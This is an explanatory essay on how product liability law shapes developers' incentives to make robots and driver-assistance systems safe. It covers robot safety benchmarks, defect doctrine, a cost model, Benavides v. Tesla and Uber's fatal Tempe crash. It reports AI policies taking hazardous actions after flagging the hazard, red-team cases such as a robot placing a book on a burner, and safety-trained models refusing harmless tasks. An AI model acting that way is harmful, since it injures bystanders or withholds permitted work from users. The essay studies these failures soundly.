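# Product liability for software and robots, and developers' incentives to align embodied AI

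## How product liability works and how it could change what a robot developer does

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for an injury the product causes. Courts developed it for lathes, tyres and cars. Injured people now use it against the makers of self-driving cars and AI-guided surgical devices, whose behaviour comes partly from a trained model rather than entirely from instructions engineers wrote.

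Liability compensates the injured and is also supposed to make products safer, because a maker that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. But a maker can also pay less by printing a warning, writing a contract that puts the loss on the buyer, or keeping the risky business in a subsidiary with no money. Its choice depends on how much each option costs and how much liability it removes.

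### Embodied AI and what it means to align it

An embodied AI system senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a combination of classical robotics and agentic AI, meaning software that plans and acts with some independence. Such a system has a body, as a factory arm does, and can also reason about new situations, as a chatbot can. The most important part here is the learned policy, the trained model that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. In many recent robots, this is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a sentence such as "put the plate on the stove" and outputs motions for the arm.

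Aligning a robot means making its learned behaviour match what its users intend and what bystanders' safety requires, including in situations it wasn't trained on. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of a home robot that has learned to pour boiling water from a kettle into a cup, and does it well. If a child's hand is over the cup one morning, the robot still pours, with the same tilt, flow and arm path as on every other morning, so it is misaligned even though it has the skill its developer trained.

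Making a model more skilled does not solve this problem. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated scenes that require the same motion but have different consequences, such as plugging an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained four models on the safe scenes only, with no hazardous instructions. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm.

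A model can also recognise a hazard and still act unsafely. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on harmless instructions in scenes that contained a hazard, such as putting away a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of episodes when asked in chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), one of which went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable rise. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. A developer that checks its robot's judgement by questioning the underlying model in text could therefore be badly misled, depending on the model it uses.

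### What a developer can buy

Developers could obviously spend money on training data, but they cannot ethically film robots scalding children. In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead took real recordings of robot arms, inserted hazards with an image editor and generated video of what would follow. They then trained an existing model on 6,000 of these clips and 6,000 safe ones, teaching it to output no motion in the hazardous scenes. Its unsafe-action rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%, but a robot that never moved would score perfectly on this test. When Chen and colleagues added examples of refusal to their training data, the models relied on surface cues wherever the safe and hazardous scenes looked or sounded alike.

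Simulation lets a developer run thousands of trials without hurting anyone. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to score robot policies on whether they complete a task and how safely they do it. Fifteen policies succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks, yet between 18% and 28% of their runs broke a safety rule, for example by pressing too hard on furniture or tilting a held object far enough to spill it. Further training on the safety scores raised one policy's share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%. The benchmark's scenes contain no people, and Perlo and colleagues warn of a persistent "reality gap" between how models act in simulation and outside it.

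A developer can also pay people to look for failures, a practice called adversarial testing or red teaming. In one test in *RedVLA* (2026), a robot was told to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it, but it put a flammable book on the burner. In another, an open drawer blocked the arm, which kept pushing with a force above 100 newtons.

Limits on force and on where the machine may operate do not depend on the learned policy being right. Barez argues for zones around people that a robot's arm cannot enter, and for a physical emergency brake. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes connecting the learned policy to separate low-level safety controllers. Such limits can still fail when software must decide where to draw them. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) describes 30 trials of a four-legged robot whose system inferred safe boundaries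 from camera images. The remaining failures came from misreading the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

Finally, a developer can keep monitoring its product after the sale, collecting logs and incident reports and sending out corrected software. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that learned systems can continue training throughout their working life, which makes them easier to repair than a tyre.

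All this costs money, and some of it makes the robot less useful. The safest models in Alt's tests showed signs of refusing harmless tasks, and a robot that keeps a metre away from every child is of limited use in a family kitchen.

### Negligence, strict liability and the need for a defect

An injured person can seek compensation from a maker mainly through negligence or strict product liability. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, so the claimant has to show what a careful developer would have done and that this one did less. For a robot, that means evidence about data collection, training and testing. Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, issued the classic US statement of this rule in 1965, as section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts. Section 402A makes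 a seller liable for a defective product even if the seller exercised "all possible care". Most states have adopted it, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook.

Although product liability is called strict, the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Fernández Llorca and colleagues contrast this with a broader form of strict liability, in which whoever carries on a dangerous activity pays for the harm its danger causes, even if nothing was defective. Product liability is more favourable to a robot maker, which pays nothing if its robot hurts someone but a court finds no defect in the robot.

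So a great deal turns on what counts as a defect. The Third Restatement, from 1998, lists three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as one arm in a thousand that leaves the factory with a cracked joint.
- A design defect is a danger built into every unit, which a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided.
- A failure to warn is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

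Courts use two tests for a design defect, both set out in the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A jury may weigh how grave and how likely the danger is, and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a California jury instruction, treats the tests as alternatives, so a product that passes one can still be defective under the other.

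The consumer-expectations test suits the kettle case well, because ordinary people know without an engineer's help that a household robot should not pour boiling water over a hand. It works much less well for a surgical navigation system that drifts by two millimetres, because ordinary people have no settled idea of how accurate such a device should be. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California confined the test to cases that the everyday experience of a product's users can settle, and left the rest to the risk-utility test.

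The burden of proof can decide a design-defect case. In California, the *Barker* court held that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, because the maker holds the technical evidence. In Texas, a 1993 statute requires the claimant to prove that a safer alternative design existed. A family suing over the same scald could have very different chances of winning in the two states.

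Gabison and Xian (2025) observe in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that risk-utility analysis looks a lot like negligence. The *Barker* court distinguished the two on the ground that the jury judges the product, with hindsight, rather than the maker's conduct. A developer that took every sensible precaution could therefore still lose. But the court also said that its rule did not make the manufacturer an insurer for every injury.

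### Why a learned policy fits the manufacturing category badly

Manufacturing defects are the easiest for a claimant to prove, because the claimant can compare the defective unit with a good one or with the design drawings. The Texas Supreme Court required this comparison in *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), a case in the CALI chapter. A pickup truck's rear axle had come loose, and a jury had awarded its owner $215,380. The court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output.

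The robot that scalded the child runs a policy stored as a file of numbers, and every robot of the same model and software version carries an identical copy. Each of them would have poured in the same position. The *Barker* court explained that comparing a product with its plans or with other units cannot reveal a flaw in the design they all share.

A claimant might answer that the developer never intended the robot to scald anyone, so its behaviour departs from the intended design. This argument has some force if the developer wrote down a requirement, such as stopping when a hand is within 20 centimetres, and the policy does not meet it. Applied generally, though, it would turn nearly every design defect into a manufacturing defect, since few makers intend their products to injure people. Robots will still have true manufacturing defects, such as a miscalibrated camera or a corrupted software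 download. Robots that keep learning in their owners' homes are harder to classify, because after a few months they may all differ from one another.

Most alignment failures will therefore reach court as alleged design defects, and in many states the claimant will need to point to a reasonable alternative design, such as stabilising legs for a loader. For a learned policy, the alternative might be different training data, but it is difficult to show that different data would have prevented the particular injury. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that learned systems are so opaque and unpredictable that an expert would struggle to prove a defect and its causal link to the harm, even with access to the developer's training data and logs. A separate sensor that cuts power to the arm when a hand comes near is much easier to describe to a jury. If developers respond to the claims they expect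 to lose, this difference should push them towards physical limits sooner than towards better training. Published results such as those in *RoboShackles* and *SafeVLA-Bench* could reduce the difference by giving claimants evidence that a safer way of training existed.

### Whether a warning is enough

Warnings are cheap, so it matters a great deal whether a warning can replace a safer design. Older American law largely allowed this. Under comment j to section 402A, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and a product that was safe when used as the warning directed was not defective.

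The Texas Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Goodrich made a 16-inch tyre that could explode if mounted on a 16.5-inch rim. A prominent label, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned never to do this. Roberto Martinez mounted the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim that he believed was 16 inches, and it exploded. He claimed that a stronger bead, the steel-wire hoop that holds a tyre to its rim, would have prevented the accident; he had no complaint about the label. Competitors were using a stronger bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich began putting it in some of its own tyres in 1991, a year after it made the one that injured Martinez. Thirty-four other lawsuits had alleged similar accidents, but litigation is only one possible reason for Goodrich's change, since its rivals were already using the safer bead.

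The court upheld the award of actual damages. It followed the Third Restatement, under which a maker must design out a danger if it reasonably can, rather than warn about it. A warning remains one factor for the jury to weigh. The dissenting judges would have held that Goodrich's label made the tyre reasonably safe as a matter of law.

### The developer's calculation

A simple model shows why that disagreement matters for alignment. It starts from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, where the best level of care is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected losses from accidents. A developer's own costs differ from this in two respects: it may pay only part of the loss, and it can spend money on making that part smaller. It therefore minimises

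x + s + p(x)·q(s)·D

where x is spending on precaution, s is spending on risk shifting, p is the chance of harm, D is the size of the loss and q is the share of the loss that the developer pays. The last term, p·q·D, is its expected liability. Precaution lowers p. Risk shifting lowers q and leaves the injuries as they were.

A hypothetical fleet of home robots causes 20 injuries a year, at $1 million each. The developer expects to pay 60% of the losses (q = 0.6). It can spend $5 million on training that halves the injuries. It can also spend $0.2 million on a warning that prevents no injuries but cuts q to 0.3 because courts give it weight.

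| Developer buys | Injuries a year | Its spending | Its liability | Its total cost | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | $0 | $12m | $12m | $20m |
| Training | 10 | $5m | $6m | $11m | $15m |
| Warning | 20 | $0.2m | $6m | $6.2m | $20.2m |
| Both | 10 | $5.2m | $3m | $8.2m | $15.2m |

The developer buys the warning and skips the training. Total social cost, which counts every injury no matter who pays for it, is then $20.2 million, compared with $15 million with training alone. If courts give the warning no weight, q stays at 0.6 and the warning wastes $0.2 million, so the developer buys the training.

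A dollar of precaution pays for itself only if it prevents more than 1/q dollars of harm. The training prevents $2 of harm per dollar spent, so it is worth buying at a q of 0.6, where the threshold is $1.67, but not at 0.3, where the threshold is $3.33. If a weaker warning cut q only to 0.55, the developer would buy both the warning and the training.

The example is deliberately extreme, since many real warnings prevent some injuries. More importantly, it assumes that training has no effect on q. If courts decided that a robot with the extra training was not defective, the developer would pay nothing for the ten remaining injuries. Training would then cost it $5 million in total, compared with $6.2 million for the warning. Shavell similarly argues that, under negligence, a party has a stronger incentive to take due care if doing so removes its liability entirely than if it only makes liability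 less likely. For robots, this works only if courts can tell adequate training from inadequate training and developers can predict what courts will decide.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), drawing on the empirical literature, reports that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, and that its effect on innovation is mixed.

### What else lowers the developer's share

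Some of the reduction in q costs the developer nothing. Many victims never sue, because the injury is minor, a lawyer is expensive, or they blame themselves. If four in ten victims, with average losses, never sue, that alone lowers q to 0.6. Others sue but cannot prove a defect in a system whose workings no expert can fully explain. Some legal systems also excuse a maker if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

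Contracts move losses too, and their effect on safety depends on who takes on the loss. A hospital that agrees to cover a robot maker's liability has a reason to choose a safer robot and the bargaining power to demand one, so some of the incentive can survive the transfer. A child who never signed a contract has no such bargaining power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contracts divide losses between the firms but not with the person harmed, and that any party not exposed to losses will tend to invest too little in prevention. Some jurisdictions forbid makers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people.

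Liability also deters firms less when they can't pay the full judgment. Shavell gives the example of a party with $30,000 that faces a judgment of $100,000. It can lose only $30,000, so it takes no more care than if the harm had been $30,000. Shavell shows that under strict liability, a party with few enough assets takes no care at all. A robotics start-up could be in this position after one serious house fire, and a large company can create it deliberately by putting its robots in a subsidiary with few assets.

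Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish a cap of this kind from a proportional cut in liability, such as occurs when some victims never sue. The two can affect precaution differently. If a firm has $10 million and its robot might cause a $100 million fire, a design change that limited the damage to $50 million would save the firm nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. If the firm instead paid 30% of every loss, with no cap, the same change would save it $15 million per fire.

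Insurance only partly fills the gap. Firms that cannot pay have little reason to buy it, since much of the premium covers losses they would never have borne. Shavell (2005) later examined minimum asset requirements, which bar a party from an activity unless it has enough money to pay for the harm. For firms that do insure, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily check whether a robot has an emergency brake and price the policy accordingly. But insurers may be unable to judge, in Shavell's example, how well a power company trains its nuclear plant operators, and coverage then weakens the company's motive to train them. An insurer may find it just as hard to judge how well a robot has been trained.

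## Benavides v. Tesla: a driver-assistance system and a driver who was told to watch the road

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to decide whether Tesla was liable for a crash that happened when a driver it had told to watch the road looked away. Tesla had issued many warnings, but the two victims were bystanders who had no reason to have read them.

The car was running Autopilot. Its cruise control keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation, so the driver must supervise it at all times.

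### The crash at Key Largo

Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autosteer kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

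The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.

McGee blamed himself when he called the emergency services. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

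In the three months the driver had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for ignoring its prompts. The parties called each lockout a "strikeout". It lasted only until he put the car into park and back into drive, and on average he had Autopilot running again after two and a half minutes. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash, and one more chime would have triggered another.

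### Which claims survived

Tesla asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge dismiss claims before trial if no reasonable jury could accept them. The judge must read the evidence in the claimants' favour, so a claim that survives is still unproven. On 26 June 2025 Judge Bloom dismissed two of the four claims and let the other two go to trial.

Bloom dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim. The plaintiffs had argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, since experts had not settled how to classify them. She called this argument "specious". The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from the one Tesla designed. Her ruling does not bind other courts, but it supports the view that injured people will have to argue that a learned policy was defectively designed.

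The negligent misrepresentation claim also failed. Florida requires plaintiffs to have relied on the false statement themselves, and neither Benavides nor Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said. A bystander therefore cannot use this claim against a manufacturer whose advertising misled the driver.

The failure-to-warn claim survived, for reasons that other developers could easily act on. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and said that relying on cruise control to avoid a collision could cause death. Bloom thought these warnings appeared clear and accurate, but McGee had never read them. In Florida, a driver's failure to read a warning normally defeats such a claim, because better wording would not have reached him either. But Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla had made the manual, which drivers opened on the car's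 touchscreen, too hard to find.

Other touchscreen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom held that these were instructions rather than warnings, because they did not mention injury or death. A maker could fix both problems by adding a sentence to the screen and making owners page through the manual. Neither change would probably have affected the behaviour of a man who had sat through 23 lockouts.

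Tesla has a harder time answering the design-defect claim by pointing to its warnings. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that a claimant can win on the consumer-expectations test alone, without proving a reasonable alternative design, though the *Benavides* plaintiffs offered alternatives anyway.

### What the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to build

Their simplest proposal was geofencing, or using the car's location to stop Autopilot from running on unsuitable roads. The car could already identify the class of road it was on, and one of Tesla's experts accepted that the company could have imposed the limit. General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system this way. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had urged Tesla and five other carmakers to do the same, but Tesla had not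 responded.

Tesla argued that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where to use the system. It also argued that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Bloom left the comparison with Super Cruise to the jury. She pointed out that Tesla already blocked Autosteer when a door was open or the seatbelt was unfastened, so it did not leave every decision to the driver.

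The plaintiffs also wanted better driver monitoring. Tesla judged attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. According to Tesla, the car detected McGee's hands during the 20 seconds before the crash, so he passed this check while paying no attention to the road. Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, favoured a camera that watches the driver's face. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, proposed a one-week lockout after a strikeout.

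Tesla objected that nobody could know whether a lockout would have been in force that day, because longer suspensions would have changed the timing of McGee's strikeouts. Bloom replied that either the threat of a lockout would have improved McGee's driving, or he would have kept misusing Autopilot and been much more likely to be locked out.

A better objection is that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed with Autopilot switched off. Both experts conceded this, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Moore's evidence that lockouts change behaviour came partly from undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, so it is weak support for a measured safety benefit. But the plaintiffs only had to show that the design was more likely than not a substantial cause of the crash.

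The last complaint was that the car detected the obstacles and did nothing. Tesla said that it had designed automatic braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no other car of the time would have stopped. Neither of the plaintiffs' experts named one that would have. That omission did not defeat the braking theory under Florida's consumer-expectations test, but it might have in Texas, where the claimant must prove a safer alternative design.

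Cummings also said that Tesla had labelled barriers in its vision system's training data only on or near highways, which left Autopilot effectively blind on a road like this one. She used this to argue that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off such roads, but did not present the labelling itself as a defect. This is consistent with claimants finding it easier to prove that a machine's use should have been limited than that its training was faulty.

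### The name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's statements

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Cummings acknowledged that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users, and McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving.

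The plaintiffs also relied on what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told the public. In a 2016 commercial, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Musk had said that the car's forward radar gave it "superhuman sensors". Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would make driving less safe, probably by the following year.

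McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase, but they still mattered because whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think. Bloom held that Tesla's publicity could have led an ordinary buyer to trust Autopilot to avoid collisions.

The statements also supported the claim for punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For a carmaker, that means recklessness equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom held that a jury could find such recklessness here, because Tesla had ignored the NTSB's warning, could have restricted Autopilot, and had arguably misrepresented its limits. Four months earlier, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Bloom distinguished *Banner*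 because it was decided at an earlier stage and on less evidence.

WSHB, a law firm writing for companies that face such claims, advises makers to treat marketing and public statements as potential trial exhibits. Following this advice would reduce their liability, but it could also prevent crashes if it led drivers to trust the system less.

### The verdict and its arithmetic

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Fortune (2025). It set total compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides that share into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing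 its total to about $243 million.

Fault-sharing and punitive damages have opposite effects on q, the share of the loss that a developer pays. Tesla's bill now depends on what the appeal court does with the punitive award:

| If the appeal court... | Punitive damages | Tesla pays | Share of the $129m loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the award alone | $200m | $242.6m | 188% |
| Limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share | $127.7m | $170.3m | 132% |
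| Limits them to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.6m | $85.1m | 66% |
| Removes them | $0 | $42.6m | 33% |

If Tesla bears 33% of the cost of the harm, a dollar of precaution pays for itself only if it prevents about $3 of harm. At 188%, preventing 53 cents of harm is enough, so a maker would overspend on safety if every crash ended this way, but very few do. If one crash in ten led to such a verdict and nine equally serious ones cost Tesla nothing, Tesla would bear about 19% of the cost on average.

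Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, which Fortune (2025) reported from a court filing. Leaving aside legal costs and interest, the refusal will save Tesla money only if the appeal court removes almost all the punitive damages or overturns the finding of liability.

Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, arguing among other things that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also cited a pre-trial agreement that it said capped punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

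### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). Tesla's supporters filed their briefs on 9 July 2026.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three trade groups, one representing insurers, object to a duty to add features that were not standard in 2019. They argue that ordinary buyers did not expect geofencing, camera monitoring or braking for hazards outside the lane. They also point out that a car that brakes for more hazards will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. Their main complaint is about incentives. The plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needed these features, so Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance at all. The Chamber calls this an "innovation tax".

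The objection is strongest against the braking theory, since nobody identified a 2019 car that would have stopped. It is weaker against geofencing, because General Motors was already using it and Tesla had most of what it needed in the car. Tesla could have kept Autopilot on highways and switched it off elsewhere, a much smaller change than abandoning the technology. The cost would have been mainly commercial. A restricted version would have been worth less to McGee, who bought the car to help with a 100-mile commute and used Autopilot for between 84% and 91% of his driving time.

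The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that courts should not award them against a maker that met industry standards and tried to reduce misuse, or where someone else was mainly to blame. If punitive damages are allowed, it says, the Constitution bars them from exceeding the compensatory damages in this case. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, said after the February ruling that Tesla had put a defective Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe".

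Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce uses Tesla's $42.57 million share, which gives $127.7 million. It relies on a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the damages left after a reduction for the smoker's fault.

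Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a brief, and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia joined it. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, the three ask the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one limit. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

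### Trials Tesla won and suits it settled

Tesla had won earlier Autopilot trials by blaming the driver. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected Justine Hsu's claim that Autopilot had swerved her car into a kerb. Tesla had argued that she used it on city streets, against the manual's advice. Later that year a jury in Riverside, California, cleared the company in the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in that case had been drinking.

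In both California cases, jurors were deciding whether to compensate people who had been in the Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had made no choice about Autopilot, and Tesla could find little fault with their conduct. It could still blame McGee, the driver, which cut the compensatory damages it owed by two-thirds but did not remove its liability. In a crash with no human driver, a manufacturer would not have that defense.

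How a driver overrides the system may also matter. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way down, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a fatal Texas crash in which the driver pressed the pedal all the way down. A plaintiff in such a case would find it much harder to blame Autopilot's steering or monitoring.

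Tesla has settled many other suits. One concerned a driver named Huang, who died when his car hit a concrete barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. Marquette University Law School reports that Tesla settled that suit just before trial for an undisclosed sum. Tesla reached further confidential settlements in June and September 2026.

A settlement costs the maker money, so it can still give that maker a reason to improve its product. Other developers learn much less from it, because they don't find out how much the maker paid, and no court decides whether the design was defective or which change would have made it acceptable. A robot company deciding whether to geofence its machines can learn from Bloom's 98-page order but almost nothing from the Huang settlement. Insurers have the same problem when they set premiums. Settlements also make the public record unrepresentative, because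 a maker can pay to end its most dangerous cases and let juries hear the ones it expects to win.

Some Tesla buyers have sued over what they paid rather than over an injury. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that buyers cannot sue as a group without proof that all of them saw the statement at issue. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to let the group claims proceed. If such suits succeed, companies will have to pay for misleading product names even when nobody crashes.

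### What Tesla changed, and who prompted it

Tesla has since made several of the changes that its critics wanted.

| Date | Change | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Began using the cabin camera to check drivers' attention | Unclear |
| December 2023 | Recalled about two million cars for a software update with stronger alerts and suspensions for repeated misuse | NHTSA |
| 2024 | Added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving, its more capable system | Possibly California's motor vehicle department |
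| By June 2025 | Introduced week-long lockouts | Probably NHTSA |
| By February 2026 | Stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing | California's motor vehicle department |

The recall has the clearest cause, an NHTSA investigation that found Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida treated it as undisputed that Tesla started the recall in response to those findings. Cummings testified that the recall's suspension policy would "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had avoided fixing the problem until it was forced to in 2023, which also suggests that the regulator, rather than lawsuits, prompted the recall.

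It is harder to tell why Tesla began using the camera to monitor drivers. The NTSB had criticised its reliance on the steering wheel for this in two crash investigations, but injury suits were also pending, and the timing is consistent with either cause.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding against the company and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing by the deadline, and the department did not impose the suspension. The *Benavides* verdict may have added to the pressure, but Tesla kept using the name for months afterwards.

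Tesla did not use the recall to geofence Autopilot, the change at the centre of the plaintiffs' case. NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and told Tesla of 20 crashes since the recall. None of the changes in the table can be traced with confidence to a lawsuit. Before August 2025 no jury had made Tesla pay for a death linked to Autopilot, so the threat from juries may have been too weak to have a visible effect.

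Lawsuits can even give a maker a reason to delay improvements. When Tesla argued that no evidence showed a week-long lockout would change drivers' behaviour, Bloom replied that Tesla had since introduced one. Federal evidence rules generally bar claimants from using a later improvement to prove a defect, so that makers aren't punished for improving their products. But the rules allow such evidence for some other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the maker disputes it. A company with many pending cases might therefore hesitate to make a change that claimants have asked for.

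### The Florida bill

A company can also reduce its share of losses by changing the law. Senator Tom Leek's Florida Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in specified circumstances. It stalled in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, three weeks after Bloom upheld the verdict, though legislators can reintroduce it. 凤凰网 reports that one of the firms lobbying for Tesla in the state capital had recently begun to work specifically on liability for driver-assistance systems. Unlike a carmaker's promise to pay for crashes, such a limit would lower q for every maker without requiring any of them to make a safer car.

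## Cruise, Uber and Waymo: crashes with no driver to blame

In *Benavides*, Tesla could put much of the blame on the driver, but a company that runs its own driverless taxis has no driver to blame. It also has no buyers, so it can't argue that someone ignored the owner's manual. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise and its parent, General Motors, owned every Cruise robotaxi and had never offered one for sale to anyone else.

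Because such a company designs, owns and operates its cars, its share of each loss, q, should be close to one. It then has a reason to pay for almost any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Other people can still bear part of the loss. Another motorist may have started the crash, the injured person may have stepped into the road, and some victims never sue. Blaming a test operator behind the wheel shifts less of the loss away from the company, because US employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work.

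### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

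The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane, even as she walked across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this.

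The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, a delay the company called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

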